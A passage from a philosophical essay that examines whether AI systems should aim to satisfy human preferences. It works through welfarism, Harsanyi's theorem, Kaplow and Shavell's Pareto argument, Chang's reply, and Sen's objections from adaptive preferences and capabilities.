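A substantive welfarist must call these outcomes equally good, but a machine that adds up utilities ranks the first higher, by 17 to 15. So a preference-satisfaction target need not treat only welfare as valuable. However, the machine gives weight to the promise only because the first two heirs care about it. If they stopped caring, the machine would also rank the outcomes equally.

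A desire theorist would dispute the numbers, saying that the two heirs have higher welfare when the promise is kept because they wanted to keep it. This would restore step 2, but it would make "welfare" cover anything a person cares about. Welfarism would then exclude very little, and a critic who thinks promises matter would have reason to worry about it only if people stopped caring about promises.

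Russell has defended his approach by arguing that a machine can take its values from the people it affects. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels reports Russell's response to the complaint that cultures disagree too deeply for a machine to align with universal values. Russell agreed that cultures disagree but said this was far from impossible to handle. He said a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities would follow the supposedly communitarian values of Chinese people when its action affected only them, and the supposed individualism of Americans when it affected only Americans. When an action affected both, somebody would have to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God.

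Saying that the machine satisfies people's own preferences is a good answer to anyone who worries that it will impose its designers' moral code. It is a less good answer to people whose values include rights. Someone who believes in a right to life doesn't usually think of it as a quantity that a larger quantity could outweigh. Adding up preferences treats it as one, and so preserves what people value but not how they value it.

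Russell himself seems to want stronger protection for individuals than adding up utilities can provide. He told Gardels that if someone has a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you, we would say that your right to life wins every time, and he takes this to limit how much weight such beliefs can have. But if you would lose 1,000 units of utility and each believer would gain 1, the sum favours killing you once there are 1,001 believers. If a designer confines everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as Gölz and colleagues do, two fervent believers may be enough. Tasioulas makes the same objection with Roman spectators who would enjoy seeing Christians fed to lions. Russell needs some reason beyond the sum to say, as a believer in rights would, that the right to life wins every time.

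### What ballots leave out

A ranking also omits the reasons behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups who disagree about harmful speech. One argues that free speech enables people to find the truth and govern themselves, and the other that dignity and safety come first. If they argued, one side might persuade the other, or they might find a compromise. A system that uses preference orderings records only that the groups rank the options in opposite ways, as if one liked tea and the other coffee. It would likewise treat the abolition of slavery as a change in what people happened to prefer.

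For some questions, counting preferences is clearly the wrong procedure. In one of Sagoff's examples, as Keat reports it, a court finds out which verdict the jurors would like before they hear any evidence, then calculates which verdict has the greater net benefit. In another, an analyst assesses the Vietnam War by whether it satisfied more preferences than the alternatives, counting moral objections to the war as preferences like any other. Sagoff calls this a category mistake. The objector claimed that the war was wrong, which is either correct or incorrect, but the analyst recorded only that the objector would be dissatisfied if the war continued.

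Sagoff also points out that cost-benefit analysts never ask economists how much they would pay for their belief that policy should be efficient. Economists can defend that belief with reasons, while everyone else's beliefs are measured by willingness to pay. Designers of a preference-satisfaction machine are in a similar position. If a user thinks machines should respect rights whatever people prefer, the machine weighs that opinion as one preference among others. It never weighs the designers' opinion that machines should satisfy preferences, because that opinion is the reason it weighs preferences at all.

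### Double counting

Another problem arises when a machine adds people's judgements to their personal wants. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised it in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) when discussing external preferences, which are preferences about what other people have, do or suffer. In one of his examples, a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to use the theatre, 30 want to use the pool, and each would gain 1 unit from getting what they want. Another 20 would use neither, but they admire athletes and prefer the pool just as strongly. Adding all these preferences together favours the pool by 50 to 40, even though more residents want to use the theatre.

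The theatre wins by 40 to 30 if only welfare preferences count, but the pool wins by 50 to 40 once the preferences of the 20 admirers are included. The admirers get nothing for themselves out of the pool. Their preferences make the swimmers' interests count for more than the theatregoers', which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if we suppose that each person's utility is their own welfare plus some fraction of other people's. Write w_j for person j's welfare and a_ij for the weight that person i gives to it. Total utility is then

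Σ_j w_j × (1 + Σ_{i≠j} a_ij)

Your welfare counts double if ten admirers each give it a weight of 0.1, and counts for nothing if ten enemies each give it a weight of −0.1. An eleventh such enemy would give the machine a reason to make your life worse. If everybody cared equally about everybody else, each person's welfare would have the same multiplier, so the ranking of outcomes wouldn't change. The distortion comes from people being loved or hated unequally, and it most hurts those whom nobody likes.

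A defender of the ballot view can reply that the admirers are entitled to their opinion that sport is good for a town. Perhaps so, but then the swimmers should give their opinion too, and some of them may think the town needs a theatre more. If a total mixes what some people would enjoy with what others think is best, it measures neither. Leaving out external preferences would give a cleaner measure of welfare, but it would also exclude the wish that strangers' letters stay private, and with it much of the protection for rights that the ballot view was supposed to provide.

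### Preferences as decisions people are entitled to make

You can think that a friend's choice of career is bad for her and of no particular use to the world, and still think that it is hers to make. A designer might likewise want machines to follow people's preferences because the choices are theirs to make. This reason fits Russell's stated motive better than any theory of welfare does. It also makes step 4 false, since a machine can do what you have decided, and its ranking of outcomes need not be a judgment about which is better.

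Autonomy, as Sen and Williams use the term, is the value of being able to choose, and it adds nothing to the value of the thing chosen. They think it sensible to answer "What should I choose?" with "Whatever is most valuable", but answering "What is most valuable?" with "Whatever I would choose" leaves the word "valuable" with no content. Autonomy in this sense is easy to confuse with a principle they also discuss, which the economist John Harsanyi called preference autonomy. Harsanyi held that only an individual's own wants can be the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that individual. Despite the name, this is a theory of what is good *for* people, and a welfarist can accept it.

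Suppose a machine can predict with certainty that you would choose teaching over surgery, and it arranges a teaching post for you without asking. It has fully satisfied your preference, but you never got to decide. Tasioulas argues that there is often no single best option in choices like this, and that people develop their tastes and characters by choosing. He objects on similar grounds to theories that equate welfare with pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a person could attain either passively, for instance if the government put a happiness drug in the water supply. Russell's robot asks permission because it is uncertain what you want, so it has less reason to ask as its predictions improve. If the decision is yours by right, the robot should ask however good its predictions are.

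A designer could try to build in respect for people's choices by counting each respected choice as a good outcome and having the machine produce as many as possible. The machine would then rank outcomes by how many choices were respected rather than by welfare.

Either way, an entitlement to decide has limits, which is awkward for a target that adds up everyone's preferences. Only the owner of the letters is entitled to decide who reads them, so on this view the four readers' preferences have no authority in the matter, however many readers there are. To apply this view, a designer has to specify who gets to decide what. That already amounts to a good part of a theory of rights, which building on preferences was meant to avoid.

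Some decisions belong to people collectively. When the US government set strict limits on cotton dust in textile plants, manufacturers argued in court that the costs exceeded the benefits. In 1981, as Sagoff recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that the limits didn't have to pass a cost-benefit test. Congress had decided in 1970 to put workers' health first, as far as was feasible, and that decision was for Congress to make. The ruling didn't depend on whether stricter limits would satisfy more preferences overall. A machine that respected entitlements would also have to follow the statute, even if it calculated that most people, including workers, would prefer cheaper cloth.

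### Why doubting objective value doesn't settle the matter

Scepticism about objective value doesn't single out preference satisfaction as a machine's goal, although some people reason that if nothing is objectively valuable, preferences are all a machine could go by. If no outcome is objectively better than any other, an outcome in which more preferences are satisfied isn't objectively better either. Sceptics who tell a machine to maximise satisfied preferences have chosen a standard, just as they would have by telling it to respect privacy. They also have to choose whose preferences count, whether to use welfare preferences or all-things-considered ones, and how to combine them, none of which scepticism settles.

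Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that a designer could align a machine with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or moral values. He argues that the choice depends little on whether objective values exist. In practice, a machine would have to follow some set of beliefs about value, whether or not any such beliefs are objectively true. A community might want it to follow their shared moral beliefs just because these help people cooperate and would rule out many malicious uses. A sceptic about objective value could therefore favour a machine that refuses to open other people's letters, while someone who is sure that objective values exist, but not what they are, could favour one that satisfies preferences.

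Even a sceptic who thinks that nothing has value unless somebody wants it needn't measure value by how much people want it. Sen and Williams separate these two ideas. Being wanted could be a condition that a thing must meet before it counts at all, and a mild wish to keep one's own letters private might then count for more than a strong wish to read someone else's. They admit the strange consequence that a thing could be highly valuable so long as one person faintly wants it, and worthless as soon as that person stops. Measuring value by the strength of desire avoids this sudden drop, but it makes the strong wish to read someone else's letters count for more than the mild wish to keep one's own private.

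## Proofs that unanimity requires welfarism

Some economists have tried to establish welfarism without first settling why preferences matter. They begin with the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better, and if everyone is indifferent, the two are equally good. Sen doesn't accept the principle as a universal rule, but *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) notes that even he sees something central in the idea that a community cannot reject a preference all its members share. With a few further assumptions, the economists prove that only people's utilities can affect how good an outcome is. If they are right, a designer who wants a machine to respect unanimity can't also count rights or fairness as separate considerations.

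### Harsanyi's theorem

AI researchers usually cite a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. In a later paper, which Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi derives it from three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences meet the conditions for maximising expected utility, so person j has a utility function U_j.
2. The moral ranking of whoever is judging meets the same conditions, so it has a utility function W.
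3. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the judge ranks A above B.

It follows that

W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight a_j greater than zero.

If the judge must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

An example shows why the judge must add up people's utilities. Suppose two people's utilities are (10, 0) in outcome A, (0, 10) in B and (5, 5) in C. Each person is indifferent between C and a fair coin toss between A and B, since both give an expected utility of 5. The judge should then be indifferent too, so W(C) must lie exactly halfway between W(A) and W(B). A judge who favours the worst-off would score C above both A and B, and so would prefer C to the toss when neither person does. With equal weights, choosing A outright is also as good as tossing the coin, but the economist Peter Diamond thought that choosing A outright was unfair to the person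 who gets nothing.

In AI research, the machine takes the judge's place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual argument that if the machine and the people it serves all maximise expected utility, and the machine prefers whatever they all prefer, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. To justify equal weights, researchers can use another of Harsanyi's arguments. Someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of ending up as any of the n people in them, would maximise the average utility, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n. Rawls used a very similar thought experiment to defend giving priority to the worst-off, a conclusion Harsanyi attributes to a highly irrational decision rule.

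Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument, partly because they deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. A machine that didn't maximise it could rank lotteries by the lowest expected utility anyone gets from them. It would be indifferent between C and the toss, as both people are, and would still give priority to the worst-off. But its ranking would depend only on utilities, so dropping this assumption removes the need to add utilities up but leaves welfarism in place.

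Equal weights also mean little until we can compare one person's utilities with another's. Harsanyi thinks we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with their tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people who are alike in these respects react alike. He accepts that no observation can test this assumption directly.

### Whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had not shown that anyone should add up *welfare*, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities need not be proportional to it.

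Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. They would then be cautious enough to accept a guaranteed welfare of 25 in place of an even chance of 100 or 0. Now compare two outcomes with welfare levels (100, 0) and (25, 25). The utilities are (10, 0) and (5, 5), so Harsanyi's rule ranks the outcomes equally. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would prefer the first, because its total welfare is 100 rather than 50.

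The philosopher John Broome suggested a reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Perhaps we have no clear idea of how much better one outcome is for someone than another, apart from the risks it would be worth taking to get it. In that case, the square roots are the real measure of welfare, and the numbers 100 and 25 have no meaning of their own.

Even if Broome is wrong, the example counts only against sum-ranking. Each person's utility still depends only on that person's own welfare, so a judge who adds utilities is ranking outcomes by welfare, with extra concern for people who have little of it. The objection is more serious for welfarism when utility also depends on other things. Harsanyi says that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish. If a donor's utility rises because a stranger gets the donor's kidney, the sum includes more than each person's own welfare.

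### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

People can also agree on a choice because they disagree about the facts. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) gave the example of two men who agree to fight a duel, each confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth +1, losing is worth −5, and each man is 90 per cent sure he will win. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both prefer fighting to staying at home, which is worth 0. But one man will lose, so their combined payoff will be −4 whoever wins. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

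Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs, a condition that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention in a footnote. Andrew Critch and Russell showed in 2017 that the weight a machine gives each person can't stay fixed without this assumption, if the machine must follow a plan that can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another, as each of them judges it. The weights must shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true. Someone whose forecasts keep failing would gradually lose influence over the machine, having agreed to the plan only because they expected their forecasts to succeed.

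A designer could choose to respect unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities, as Gilboa and colleagues propose, but the result would still be a weighted sum of utilities. Spurious unanimity is therefore a good reason to limit the Pareto principle in risky choices, but not a reason to count anything besides utilities. The other proofs avoid spurious unanimity by comparing complete outcomes, which involve no uncertainty.

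### The welfarism theorem

Harsanyi's theorem establishes welfarism and sum-ranking together. In the 1970s, several economists proved a theorem that yields welfarism alone and needs no lotteries. It concerns procedures for ranking options, and has three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the facts turn out to be.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is equally well off in two options, the options are equally good.
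- **Independence:** how two options rank depends only on facts about those two.

In the original version, only the utilities vary from case to case, so the theorem can't show how a procedure would respond if other facts changed. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) removes this limitation by letting the other facts vary too. Its independence condition allows a procedure to consider promises, rights and anything else, provided that these are facts about the two options it is comparing.

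In the letters case, the welfare levels are (10, 4, 4, 4, 4) if the letters stay closed and (2, 7, 7, 7, 7) if the others open them. Suppose the same five people could instead move a garden bench, which would change each person's welfare exactly as opening the letters would, but would invade nobody's privacy. The theorem implies that a procedure which favours keeping the letters closed must also favour leaving the bench where it is.

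The proof considers four cases. Wherever the table has an entry, options 1 and 3 have welfare levels of (10, 4, 4, 4, 4), and options 2 and 4 have (2, 7, 7, 7, 7).

| Case | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | letters closed | letters opened | – | – |
| B | letters closed | letters opened | bench stays | bench moved |
| C | bench stays | bench moved | bench stays | bench moved |
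| D | bench stays | bench moved | – | – |

Nothing about options 1 and 2 changes between A and B, so by independence they rank the same way in both. In B, everyone is as well off in option 3 as in option 1, and as well off in option 4 as in option 2, so by Pareto indifference 3 and 4 must rank the way 1 and 2 do. Nothing about 3 and 4 changes between B and C, so their ranking stays the same, and by Pareto indifference 1 and 2 must rank the way 3 and 4 do in C. Nothing about 1 and 2 changes between C and D. Options 1 and 2 therefore rank the same way in D, where they concern a bench, as in A, where they concern private letters. The same steps work for any other fact that isn't about welfare.

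The proof needs an unrestricted domain because it uses cases B and C whether or not they could ever arise. Blackorby and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of what can happen without one. Two people face four options, and the only fact besides welfare is whether the first person is fat or thin. Only two cases are permitted. The first person is fat in options 1 and 4 in one case, and in options 2 and 3 in the other. No option has the same facts in both cases, so independence never applies. A procedure could then add up welfare in one case and give the worse-off person three times as much weight in the other. A designer can make little use of this loophole, because a machine's rule has to be ready before anyone knows who its users will be or what they will want.

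Welfarism does not guarantee impartiality either, since a procedure could count one person's welfare double. The usual remedy is to require that swapping two people's welfare levels leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone might object that one of them works harder and deserves more. Blackorby and colleagues therefore swap the two people's other characteristics, including how hard they work, along with their welfare. This condition alone allows hard work to affect the ranking, but their other conditions rule that out.

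Pareto indifference already contains much of the conclusion. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) defends Pareto indifference by appeal to a principle from the philosopher Robert Goodin: an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise we may recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. But someone who thinks that keeping a promise to a dead relative makes the world better, although nobody gains, has already rejected Goodin's principle. The theorem won't persuade this person, but it does show that if they accept independence and a general rule, they can avoid welfarism only by rejecting Pareto indifference.

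### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Someone who believes in rights might give up Pareto indifference and keep the milder claim that an outcome is better if everyone strictly prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that even this claim conflicts with giving weight to anything but utilities. Their only added assumption is continuity, which means that for some good everyone wants, such as money, a small enough change in how much people have makes only a small change in how good the outcome is.

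Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, explain the proof with an example from accident law. Under a fair regime, wrongdoers compensate their victims. Under an unfair one, wrongdoers pay higher fines instead and social insurance compensates the victims, leaving everyone exactly as well off as under the fair regime. If fairness has any weight of its own, the fair regime must rank higher. Suppose the unfair regime saves a little on administration, so everyone gets an extra penny. By continuity, a small enough saving can't reverse the ranking, so the fair regime still ranks higher even though everyone prefers the unfair one.

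The rule that subtracts 5 from total welfare for each violation of privacy can rank an outcome lower even when everyone prefers it. Suppose the others open the letters without asking, the owner turns out not to mind, and the readers find them dull. Everyone's utility is the same as if the letters had stayed closed, (10, 4, 4, 4, 4), but the score falls from 26 to 21. If everyone also gains 0.5 in utility, all five prefer the outcome with open letters, but its score is only 23.5.

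The rule changes its ranking once the five people's gains add up to more than 5. With a penalty of P and n people, the average gain forgone per person in such a conflict is therefore always less than P/n. For a penalty of 5, this limit is 1 unit with five people and five millionths of a unit with a million people. Kaplow and Shavell are right that any penalty will sometimes make everyone worse off, but a modest one may do so only by trivial amounts.

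Kaplow and Shavell also have an argument that doesn't assume continuity. It considers a case where everyone is in the same position, equally likely to cause an accident or suffer one, and with the same costs. If a fairness principle favours a law that produces less welfare than another, everyone must be worse off under that law, because they all fare alike. They think this case is especially important for anyone who tests moral principles by the Golden Rule or by asking what people would choose without knowing their own position.

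Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) objected that the continuity proof covers only one society at a time, with a fixed set of preferences. The proof therefore allows one society to add up utilities and another to favour the worst-off, for reasons unrelated to welfare. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was true but irrelevant. They argued that people who want the punishment to fit the crime want this within their own society, and would not be content with a purely welfarist society whose formula for combining utilities reflected some fact about its past.

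### Using fairness only where people disagree

Chang tries to keep both fairness and unanimity by limiting when fairness applies. On this view, principles of fairness are for settling disputes, and there is no dispute when everyone prefers the same outcome. Everyone has a right to the fairest outcome available, but they can all agree to waive it. In the letters case, the owner would lose if the letters were opened and can insist that they stay closed, however much the readers would gain. But if all five people prefer the letters open, they can open them.

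This violates continuity, because the tiniest gain to everyone overrides any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell reply that nobody who took fairness seriously would let a billionth of a cent outweigh it. Making fairness absolute wouldn't help either, since the letters would then have to stay closed even if opening them made all five people rich. Chang answers that someone who loses even a penny has to make a sacrifice for others and can ask whether that is fair, while nobody has to make one if everyone gains, so the size of the gain doesn't matter. I find this persuasive for rights that protect a particular person, like the owner of the letters, who can decide whether to insist on them.

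The cost to independence is harder to accept. Kaplow and Shavell imagine three regimes:

- In A, Bill is very rich and everyone else is close to starving, but nobody has violated anyone's rights.
- In B, everyone else is much better off, and Bill is a cent poorer because of a trivial violation of his rights.
- In C, there are no violations either. Bill is much poorer than in A, and the others are better off than in A but not as well off as in B.

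A beats B because Bill can insist on his right, B beats C because everyone prefers B, and C beats A because it does far more good and violates no rights, so the ranking is circular. Chang's procedure avoids the circle by making the choice depend on which regimes are possible. It picks A if only A and B are possible, and B if C is possible too. So C can change the choice between A and B even though nobody is going to choose C. The same can happen with the Borda count, which pooled training applies to people's comparisons.

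Chang replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that the example is unreasonable, since any sensible theory of fairness would count mass starvation against A. That answers the case of Bill, but the circle can appear with less extreme options whenever a principle of fairness conflicts with unanimity. Chang's better defence is that the availability of C does matter, because people decide whether to waive a right partly by considering what they would get if they didn't.

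Chang also mentions a simpler way to satisfy the Pareto principle, which is to rank outcomes by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. This keeps independence but gives up continuity. It would rarely protect private letters, because it would do so only when opening them left welfare exactly balanced.

### When the preferences include moral views

The proofs work for any numbers, whether those numbers come from welfare preferences or all-things-considered preferences, but the Pareto principle is a different claim in each case.

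The three heirs are equally well off whether they keep or break the promise to their dead relative, so a Pareto principle about welfare makes the two outcomes equally good. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves will reject that principle. But two of the heirs would rather keep the promise, and the third doesn't mind. A Pareto principle about overall preferences therefore doesn't make the outcomes equally good, and Harsanyi's version of it favours keeping the promise.

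The Pareto principle is much harder to reject when the preferences include moral views, because those preferences already reflect any moral objections people have. But the conclusion is then only formal welfarism. To conclude that only welfare matters, we would also have to assume that satisfying people's moral preferences is part of their own welfare, which critics of desire theories deny. An argument therefore equivocates if it defends the Pareto principle in terms of overall preferences and then draws a conclusion about welfare.

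Blackorby and colleagues avoid this mistake. Their conditions are explicitly about welfare, and they treat preferences only as a proxy that can fail when people are badly informed or not pursuing their own interests. They therefore argue for substantive welfarism, but they rely on the version of the Pareto principle that a believer in promises rejects. Kaplow and Shavell count people's tastes for fairness as part of their utility. Chang points out that if even one person always prefers the fair outcome, people can't unanimously prefer an unfair one, so fairness no longer conflicts with the Pareto principle.

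A machine serving millions of people would almost certainly have at least one user who cares about fairness for its own sake. Kaplow and Shavell's conflict would then arise only in imaginary populations with no such user. A designer could reasonably decide that those populations don't matter, and drop the assumption that the rule must work for every possible set of preferences. But the rule would then depend on somebody continuing to care about fairness, and critics of preference-satisfaction targets want rights to be more secure.

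### What a defender of rights must give up

If the numbers measure welfare, the assumption to give up is the Pareto principle. Sen and Williams accept that we may well have to reject it if rights are valuable in themselves. Some outcomes will then count as better even though everyone is slightly worse off in them. This is a real drawback, but the P/n calculation shows that the loss need not be large, and anyone who believes that rights matter apart from welfare should expect to accept some loss of welfare for them.

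If the numbers measure all-things-considered preferences, giving up unanimity is much less attractive. A defender would have to say that the letters should stay closed even when everyone, including the owner and every believer in privacy, would on balance prefer them open. It makes more sense to keep unanimity and give up independence, as Chang does. The owner's wish can then outweigh the readers' stronger wishes because the letters are the owner's, while everyone remains free to agree on something else. Chang expects this to lead in practice to almost the same choices as applying fairness directly, since changes that everyone prefers are hard to find.

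Someone who defends rights as side constraints on acts can accept all of these assumptions, since they concern only which outcomes are better. But Sen's liberal paradox shows that people who exercise their rights can end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had.

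## Sen's argument that equal utilities can hide unequal value

The welfarism theorem depends on Pareto indifference. Sen attacked this assumption in two 1979 papers. He described two outcomes that don't differ in anyone's utility and asked whether they seem equally good.

### What a principle ignores

According to Sen and Williams, a moral principle requires us to ignore certain facts. Anyone who judges a country by its average income alone, for instance, must ignore how long people there live. We can test a principle by comparing two situations that differ only in something it requires us to ignore, and considering whether the difference seems to matter.

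Sen (1999) illustrates the idea with a parable in *Freedom and the Foundations of Justice*. Annapurna needs someone to clear her neglected garden, and three unemployed labourers want the job. She can't split the work, and all three would do it about equally well for about the same pay. Dinu is the poorest. Bishanno became poor only recently, is the unhappiest of the three, and would gain the most happiness from the job. Rogini has a chronic illness, which she bears cheerfully, and could pay for a cure with the wages. If Annapurna knew only one of these facts, she would have a good reason to hire the person it concerned. Since she knows all three, she has to decide which matters most. Someone who judged by happiness alone would pick Bishanno, because Dinu and Rogini are used to their troubles.

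### Redistribution and torture

The comparison in Sen's *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979), as Chang reconstructs it, involves two people and three outcomes. In x, person 2 is richer than person 1. In y, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In z, the government has left the wealth alone but lets person 1, who is a sadist, torture person 2. Total utility is higher in y and z than in x, and each person has the same utility in y as in z. These numbers fit the description, with person 1 listed first:

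- x, no change: (4, 10)
- y, redistribution: (7, 8)
- z, torture: (7, 8)

Any function that a formal welfarist uses to combine utilities gives y and z the same score. Both have a higher total utility than x (15 rather than 14), and the worst-off person has a higher utility in both (7 rather than 4). A welfarist who approves of the redistribution for either reason must therefore rank the torture just as highly. We can judge y better than z only by using information other than the utilities.

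Sen's point doesn't depend on the sadist gaining more than the victim loses. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Chang discusses, thinks we are most unlikely ever to meet a case like that. Suppose instead that the torture lowers person 2's utility by 8 units and raises person 1's by only 1, so that z becomes (5, 2). A tax that wasted most of what it took from person 2 could also produce (5, 2). Most welfarists would now call both outcomes worse than x, but they would still have to call them equally bad.

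Rawls had argued that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. In *Equality of What?*, Sen replies that the argument against welfarism doesn't need so strong a claim. Welfarism fails whether such pleasures count for nothing or for only slightly less than the pleasure of eating, because a welfarist has to accept that pleasures of equal strength count equally, whatever their source. If we weighted the sadist's gain of 3 at nine-tenths of its usual value, for example, the total for z would be 14.7 and the total for y would still be 15.

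Chang notes that Robert Goodin finds Sen's phrase "non-utility information" misleading, because facts about why people want things are still facts about their utilities. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Sen's argument against welfarism. Welfarism considers only how much utility people get, so a utility of 7 counts the same whether it comes from a meal or from someone's screams.

A better reply for a welfarist is to give up consequentialism and say that y and z are equally good outcomes, but that the government acts wrongly in z. We can test this reply by asking what a bystander should hope for if they can't affect what happens and don't yet know whether the government chose y or z. If the bystander should hope for y, then z is the worse outcome, and the difference isn't only about what the government may do. I think most people would hope for y.

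### People as locations of utility

Sen and Williams write that utilitarians see persons as "locations of their respective utilities", the sites where desire, pleasure and pain occur. Once utilitarians know how much utility a person has, they have no direct interest in anything else about that person. Sen and Williams accept that a person's attachments, plans and ambitions usually affect utility, but they object that utilitarians give these things importance only because, and only as far as, they affect utility.

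One response is that something matters only if people desire it, but that the strength of their desire doesn't measure how much it matters. We can then give the poor person's wish for food more weight than the sadist's equally strong wish to torture. We could also give more weight to people's wishes about their own lives than to their wishes about other people's. Sen and Williams point out that this already amounts to rejecting welfarism, even though it keeps a special role for what people want.

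It is also doubtful that a thing has to be wanted in order to matter. Under a brutal regime, a person may not have the courage to desire freedom. Others may never have experienced it, or may have grown up learning not to want it. If only wanted things matter, freedom has no value for these people, and the regime has made it worthless by frightening them. Sen and Williams think that freedom, like a fair deal, can be valuable even to someone who doesn't desire it.

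### Lowered hopes

Preferences that people have fitted to what they can get are often called adaptive preferences. *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* (Benicourt, 2008) collects passages from the 1980s in which Sen returned to them. His examples include a beggar without hope, a landless labourer with insecure work and a housewife under her husband's control. Each may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant misery would make it hard to keep going. If we judge by happiness or satisfied desire, such people can look as well off as people who have far more.

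Sen finds two faults in judging well-being by utility. The first, which he calls physical-condition neglect, is that hunger and illness count only through their effect on a person's state of mind. The second, valuation neglect, is that utility leaves out the person's own judgement of what is worth having, which is different from wanting something or feeling content with it. The labourer might think, if anyone asked her, that a life with enough food and some security would be much better than her own, even though she doesn't spend her days longing for it.

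Valuation neglect is less of a problem for Russell's approach than for a measure of happiness. Choosing between Russell's films of possible futures, the labourer would probably pick the one in which she eats well, even if she is cheerful now. But she can only make that choice if she is shown the films, and a machine that learned from her behaviour alone would mostly have evidence of her asking for very little. Even after watching both films to the end, a person who has learned to believe that freedom is improper for someone like her may choose the one without it.

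Benicourt objects that Sen misdescribes utilitarianism. Sen distinguishes a classical version, based on happiness, from a modern one, based on the fulfilment of desire, which he traces back to Henry Sidgwick. Benicourt quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick to show that all three used happiness as the standard and defined it as pleasure and the absence of pain. The quotations are convincing about Sidgwick. However, the goal of satisfying preferences is very close to what Sen calls the modern version, so Sen's criticism can apply to AI systems even if it is unfair to Sidgwick.

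### Capabilities

*Equality of What?* describes a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. Suppose the other person's utility is the square root of income, and there are 100 units of income to divide between them.

| Rule | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| Highest total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
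| Best for the worst-off | 80 | 20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

Maximising total utility leaves the disabled person doubly worse off, because they get less utility from each unit of income and also receive fewer units. A rule that favours the person with the lowest utility gives them much more. Sen then supposes that the disabled person has a sunny temperament, or expects a reward in the next life, and so is as happy as the other person when their incomes are equal. This adds about 3.5 to the disabled person's utility at every level of income in the table. The worst-off rule now divides the income equally, and maximising the total still gives the disabled person only 20 units. Neither rule gives the disabled person extra help, although they can't get about any better than before.

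Sen doesn't think looking at people's goods instead of their utilities solves the problem. Rawls measured advantage by an index of primary goods, which include income, liberties and opportunities. By that measure, the disabled person has as much as everyone else and gets nothing extra. Sen proposes looking at what people can do with their goods. He calls being able to ride a bicycle a capability, as distinct from owning the bicycle or enjoying the ride. Basic capabilities include being able to move about, get enough to eat, have clothing and shelter, and take part in community life.

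Sen admits that it is hard to combine capabilities into one index. Somebody has to decide how to weigh being able to move about against being able to take part in public life, and Sen expects the answer to depend partly on the culture. A designer who replaced utilities with capabilities would therefore have to make the sort of judgement about other people's lives that Russell wanted to leave to those people. Sen also presents equality of basic capabilities as only a partial guide, covering the part of morality that is about equality.

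### Whether the cases refute welfarism

L. W. Sumner, who defends welfarism in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), argues that some of Sen's cases give us reason to reject some subjective theories of welfare, but no reason to think that anything other than welfare matters. On subjective theories, how well a life goes depends on the attitudes of the person living it. If the contented labourer is in fact badly off, then happiness and satisfied desire are poor measures of her welfare. Sumner's own theory is still subjective, but it defines welfare as satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous, which excludes satisfaction that comes from oppression or indoctrination.

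Welfarists who prefer an objective list theory can make the same reply. They can hold that liberty and good health make a person's life better even if that person has learned not to miss them, and still rank outcomes by welfare.

*Equality of What?* contains the distinction that Sumner needs. Sen says there that a moral claim can differ from what utility implies for two reasons. Utility may be a bad measure of a person's welfare, or the claim may not be about welfare. Sen counts both as objections to welfarism because he defines it in terms of utilities. If we define it in terms of welfare, only the second is an objection.

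The disabled person's claim to help looks like a claim about welfare. So does much of the case for capabilities, although some capabilities are harder to explain in terms of welfare. A rich person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have lunch at any time. To explain why the rich person is better off, a welfarist has to say that having an option can improve a life even when the person doesn't take it. This is plausible and consistent with welfarism.

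No improvement in the theory of welfare would answer the complaint in Sen's example of equal pay. A woman does the same work as the men in her job and earns less. She can complain that this leaves her worse off than they are, or she can simply ask why her employer should pay her less for the same work. This second complaint would be just as good if she had a private income and was better off than any of them. Sen makes the same point about exploitation, where the complaint is that workers deserve what they have produced.

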